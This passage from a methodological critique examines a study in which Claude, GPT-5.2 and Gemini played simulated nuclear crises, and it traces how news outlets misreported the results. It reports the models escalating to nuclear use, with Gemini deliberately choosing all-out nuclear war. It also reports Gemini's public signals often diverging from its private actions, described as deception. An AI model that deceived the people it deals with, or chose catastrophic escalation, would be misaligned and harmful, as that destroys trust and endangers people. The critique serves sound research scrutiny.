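The definition of tactical use is also flawed. Payne counts any action numbered 450 or above, but two of these are threats. Action 850 threatens major cities and demands surrender, and action 950 prepares a strategic strike as a last warning. A model that jumped straight to 850 would count as having used a tactical nuclear weapon even though it hadn't fired one. In one game, Claude chose 850 because it would create pressure "while staying below actual nuclear use".

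The effect on the headline result is limited. Payne reports three cases in which a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so at most three of the 20 games contained threats but no nuclear use. Removing all three would leave 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent, with an interval of 58 to 95 percent.

The figure could be lower still if it counted only the crossings that the models chose. The action just below limited nuclear use is a nuclear threat, numbered 350, so an accident that raises it by one step turns a threat into a strike. Payne doesn't report how many crossings happened this way, but the results files record accidents, so an analyst could recount them.

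The paper does separate accidents from choices for the three moves that reached 1,000, or all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in another, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Only Gemini deliberately chose 1,000, in the first-strike scenario, under a prompt in which success required "decisive nuclear action". Several footnotes nevertheless describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen 1,000.

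### Deadlines and win rates

Payne claims that deadlines transformed the models' play. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for each change.

These two results support each other less than independent results would, because they share games. Six of Claude's 12 games against other models were against GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2's three wins over Claude under deadlines are also three of Claude's four losses. GPT-5.2 also faced an easier mix of opponents under deadlines. It played Claude in three of its four games without a deadline, but it played Gemini, the weakest player overall, in five of its eight games with one.

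The evidence that GPT-5.2 escalated more with a deadline is stronger. It crossed the 450 threshold in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of its five games without one, counting its game against itself once (p = 0.007).

The cause of that difference is less clear. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, and his prompts differ in other ways too. The first-strike prompt calls for nuclear action. The regime-survival prompt mentions the nuclear taboo and then adds that "all options must be considered". In the standoff, Alpha is told that it must rely on nuclear deterrence. None of the three scenarios without a deadline mentions nuclear weapons in its text. The race for minerals is the only scenario with a deadline whose text doesn't mention them, and GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in both of its games there, which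 is the best evidence that the deadline itself matters.

More games of the same seven scenarios wouldn't solve this problem, because each scenario either always has a deadline or never does. The scenario is therefore the unit of analysis for the effect of deadlines in general. Seven scenarios can be split into groups of four and three in 35 ways, so even if every scenario with a deadline produced more escalation than every scenario without one, a two-sided permutation test could not give a p-value below 2/35, or about 0.057.

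Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would show the deadline's effect. Payne may already have some of these games. He mentions "early rounds" of the first-strike scenario in which no deadline was enforced and GPT-5.2 held back, but the tournament tables don't include the comparison.

### Who played best

Payne describes a clear hierarchy, with Claude winning 67 percent of its games against other models, GPT-5.2 50 percent and Gemini 33 percent. Each model played only 12 such games, so the exact 95 percent intervals are wide: 35 to 90 percent for Claude, 21 to 79 for GPT-5.2 and 10 to 65 for Gemini. The most lopsided of the three pairings was Claude's 5–1 record against Gemini, but two equally good players would produce a split at least that uneven about 22 percent of the time.

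The paper also reports a "modest but consistent" advantage for the side Payne designated as the aggressor, which won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If both sides were equally likely to win, the aggressor would still win at least 10 of 18 games about 41 percent of the time, so there is no good evidence of an advantage.

### Numbers that don't agree

Comparing a paper's text with its tables takes a few minutes and often reveals discrepancies. Payne writes that 86 percent of games ended in a knockout, which would be 18 of 21, but his table shows 8 of 9 without a deadline and 11 of 12 with one, a total of 19. Claude's record without deadlines is 6–0 in the main table and 7–0 in the appendix. Payne writes in a footnote that Claude beat GPT-5.2 in a standoff game with a deadline, but the results table shows GPT-5.2 winning all three of their games with deadlines.

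None of these errors changes the main findings. Other errors are more serious because they cast doubt on how many games there were. In the appendix, the text reports comeback victories in 12 games, or 35 percent, but the table next to it lists 8 of 21. Twelve is 35 percent of 34, not of 21. Some quotations also come from turns after the game's deadline, such as turn 18 of a 12-turn standoff and turn 40 of a 15-turn race for minerals.

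The most likely explanation is that some text is left over from earlier versions of the study. The scenarios and tournaments have version numbers from 7 to 12, so Payne clearly developed the game in stages. That is fine, but readers need to know how many games he played in all and how he settled on these 21. A log of the pilot games would show both.

### Prompts and rules that favor escalation

No model chose any of the eight concession options on the menu, a result Payne calls "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". With no concessions in 21 games, the upper limit on the share of games containing one is about 13 percent, so the pattern is a real feature of this set-up.

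The set-up could explain this, though. Under the scoring rule, a side that chose a lower number than its opponent lost territory on that turn, and every concession had a lower number than any act of pressure. The models didn't know the numbers, but they could see the territory change. Many of the prompts also included warnings against giving way. In the alliance scenario, both leaders read that backing down would look like strategic weakness, and in the power-transition scenarios, the declining power read that it would face challenges around the world.

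The finding also depends on which action on the menu has the value 0. That action is "Return to Start Line", which sends all forces back to their positions before the crisis. Payne treats it as the status quo, but many readers would call it a withdrawal. The models chose it 45 times.

The wording of the prompt may also have influenced the results. A commenter in a Hacker News thread about the study quotes a complaint, filed in Payne's public code repository, that the prompt for games with deadlines included a line saying nuclear options "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". The scenario prompts printed in the paper don't include this line, but anyone can check the code for it. If the prompt for games without deadlines lacks it, the two groups of games differed in yet another way.

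League and Dawson's contrary result is a further reason to suspect the prompts and rules, though their game differed from Payne's in several ways.

The evidence that nuclear threats fail to deter has similar limits. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time. For actions of 450 and above, Payne gives 18 percent in the text but 4 of 28, or 14 percent, in a table. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for 4 of 28 is 4 to 33 percent, and the true uncertainty is greater because several of the 28 actions came from the same games. The table also leaves out nuclear moves that ended the game, since the opponent had no next turn. Most important, Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. If they did so only 10 percent of the time, nuclear threats would be more effective than conventional moves.

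### Payne's case for the patterns

Payne acknowledges that 21 games can identify major patterns but can't give robust statistical confidence in every finding, and that seven scenarios are a small sample. He also predicted that newer models would soon replace the three he tested, as they since have. He still argues that the results are informative.

He points out that each model behaved in a recognizable way across scenarios. He also found similar differences in an earlier study with Alloui-Cros, in which models from the same three companies made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemma games. In those games, Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models were cooperative and Claude was flexible. Because the pattern also appeared in a different game with older models, it is less likely to be an accident of 21 runs.

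The most convincing pattern in the new study is that Gemini's actions matched its public signals less often than the other models' did. The rate was 50 percent for Gemini, about 72 percent for Claude and about 75 percent for GPT-5.2. Each rate comes from roughly 180 to 280 turns, but only 13 games. If the correlation between turns in the same game were 0.3, the gap between Gemini and Claude would be about two standard errors, so it is probably real.

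Payne's other reason is the 780,000 words of reasoning the models wrote. The program asked for each assessment and forecast before the decision and gave them to the model when it chose its action, so the model could not have written them to justify a choice it had already made. The reasoning could therefore have influenced the action, but the order doesn't prove that it did. Payne's evidence is mixed. Claude's stated reluctance to go beyond threatening cities matched its behavior, whereas GPT-5.2 often wrote that its restraint was failing and then stayed restrained. An experimenter could test for this influence by replacing a model's assessment with a different one and checking whether its action changes.

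The prompts also influenced what the models wrote. Gemini's description of its "unpredictable bravado" repeats its briefing, which describes Beta's leader as unpredictable and his style as "intuitive with bravado". Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its distinctive behavior, but the paper has no table of results by model and side to support this. His claim that models deceive "spontaneously" needs a similar qualification. The models decided when to mislead, but the harness gave them the opportunity by asking for a public signal and a private action on every turn and allowing the two to differ.

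### From the paper to the news

Payne's blog post *Shall we play a game?* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the paper, that figure covers every nuclear-level action, including mere signaling. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) repeats the blog's version.

The statement from King's College London calls tactical nuclear use less common than signaling but also quotes Payne as saying that it occurred in 95 percent of games. The statement doesn't explain that the first claim is about individual models and the second is about games. It also refers to 21 scenarios, but there were seven.

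Live Science reported tactical use in about 75 percent of games and strategic threats in about half. Those numbers are close to the shares of sides, 76 and 43 percent, so it may have reported shares of sides as shares of games. It also said that no model voluntarily started an all-out nuclear war, but Gemini did. Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* correctly counted 20 out of 21 matches but said each included a detonation, which the 450 threshold doesn't guarantee.

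Semafor's much shorter article, *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026), was more careful. It warned readers not to extrapolate from such extreme scenarios to the real world and noted that Payne hadn't used the companies' top models.

Expert readers made mistakes too. Panda and Reddie, who credit Payne with more caution than the headlines suggest, write that at least one side engaged in nuclear signaling in 95 percent of games, but this happened in every game. They also say Payne hypothesized that training with human feedback makes models quick to escalate. He hypothesized nearly the opposite, that such training makes GPT-5.2 hold back until defeat is close.

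### What the 21 games support

The table sorts the study's main claims by how well these games support them. The run counts are for one pair of models and would need to be larger if the experimenter also varied the wording.

| Claim | Status | Runs that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| These models can choose to use nuclear weapons in this game | Supported | None. One checked record is enough, such as GPT-5.2's tactical strike on the last turn of a race for minerals |
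| Nuclear use is the usual result in this set-up | Supported, but the rate is uncertain | A recount of deliberate strikes, then about 100 runs of each scenario |
| The models don't make concessions in this set-up | Supported, but the cause is unknown | The same scenarios with neutral prompts and a scoring rule that doesn't punish lower numbers |
| GPT-5.2 escalates more because of deadlines | Suggestive | All seven scenarios with and without a deadline, 20 runs of each version, for 280 games |
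| Gemini's signals are less reliable than the other models' | Suggestive | Repeated games with sides swapped, analyzed with one score per game |
| Claude is the strongest player | Suggestive | About 70 games per pairing to tell a 67 percent win rate from an even match |
| Nuclear threats rarely make an opponent back down | Suggestive | 100 continuations from a saved position after a scripted nuclear threat, and 100 after a scripted conventional move |
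| The models' written reasons explain their moves | Untested | Repeated decisions with the original assessment and with an altered one |
| Safety training restrains GPT-5.2 until defeat is close | Untested | The same games with the model before and after that training |
| AI systems in general would behave this way in a real crisis | Untested | Many models and scenarios, plus evidence from outside the game |

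Only OpenAI could carry out the experiment on safety training, and Payne accepts that nobody can prove the hypothesis from outside the company.

### Replications

A web search turned up no independent rerun of the tournament, though it could have missed a recent preprint. Payne writes that some follow-up work is under way.

Cost is a minor obstacle. The 780,000 words are roughly a million tokens. At $40 per million output tokens, the price of the most expensive models mentioned earlier, generating that much text again would cost about $40, and twenty tournaments, or 420 games, would cost about $830. Input and any hidden reasoning would cost extra.

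An exact rerun may be harder. Payne gives a dated version for Claude but not for the other two models, "gpt-5.2" and "gemini-3-flash-preview". The paper also doesn't state the temperature, so a replicator would have to look for it in the code. If the original models are no longer available, a rerun with newer ones would test whether the patterns persist but could not show whether the original numbers were typical.

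### A reader's checklist

Most of these checks need only the paper, its appendices and a calculator for exact intervals.

1. Decide which kind of claim the headline makes: existence, rate, comparison, cause or generality.
2. Count how many times the researchers played an identical condition, with the same models, sides, scenario and settings.
3. Read the definition of the event. Check whether it includes threats, accidents or default moves.
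4. Find the number of games behind each percentage and compute an interval from that, not from turns, words or players.
5. List everything that changed along with the supposed cause.
6. Read the prompts and the scoring rule, and ask which moves they reward.
7. Check the totals in the text against the tables.
8. Look for the number of games played in all, including pilots, and for a plan dated before the results.
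9. Trace any figure in a news story back to the table it came from.
10. Search for a rerun by somebody else.
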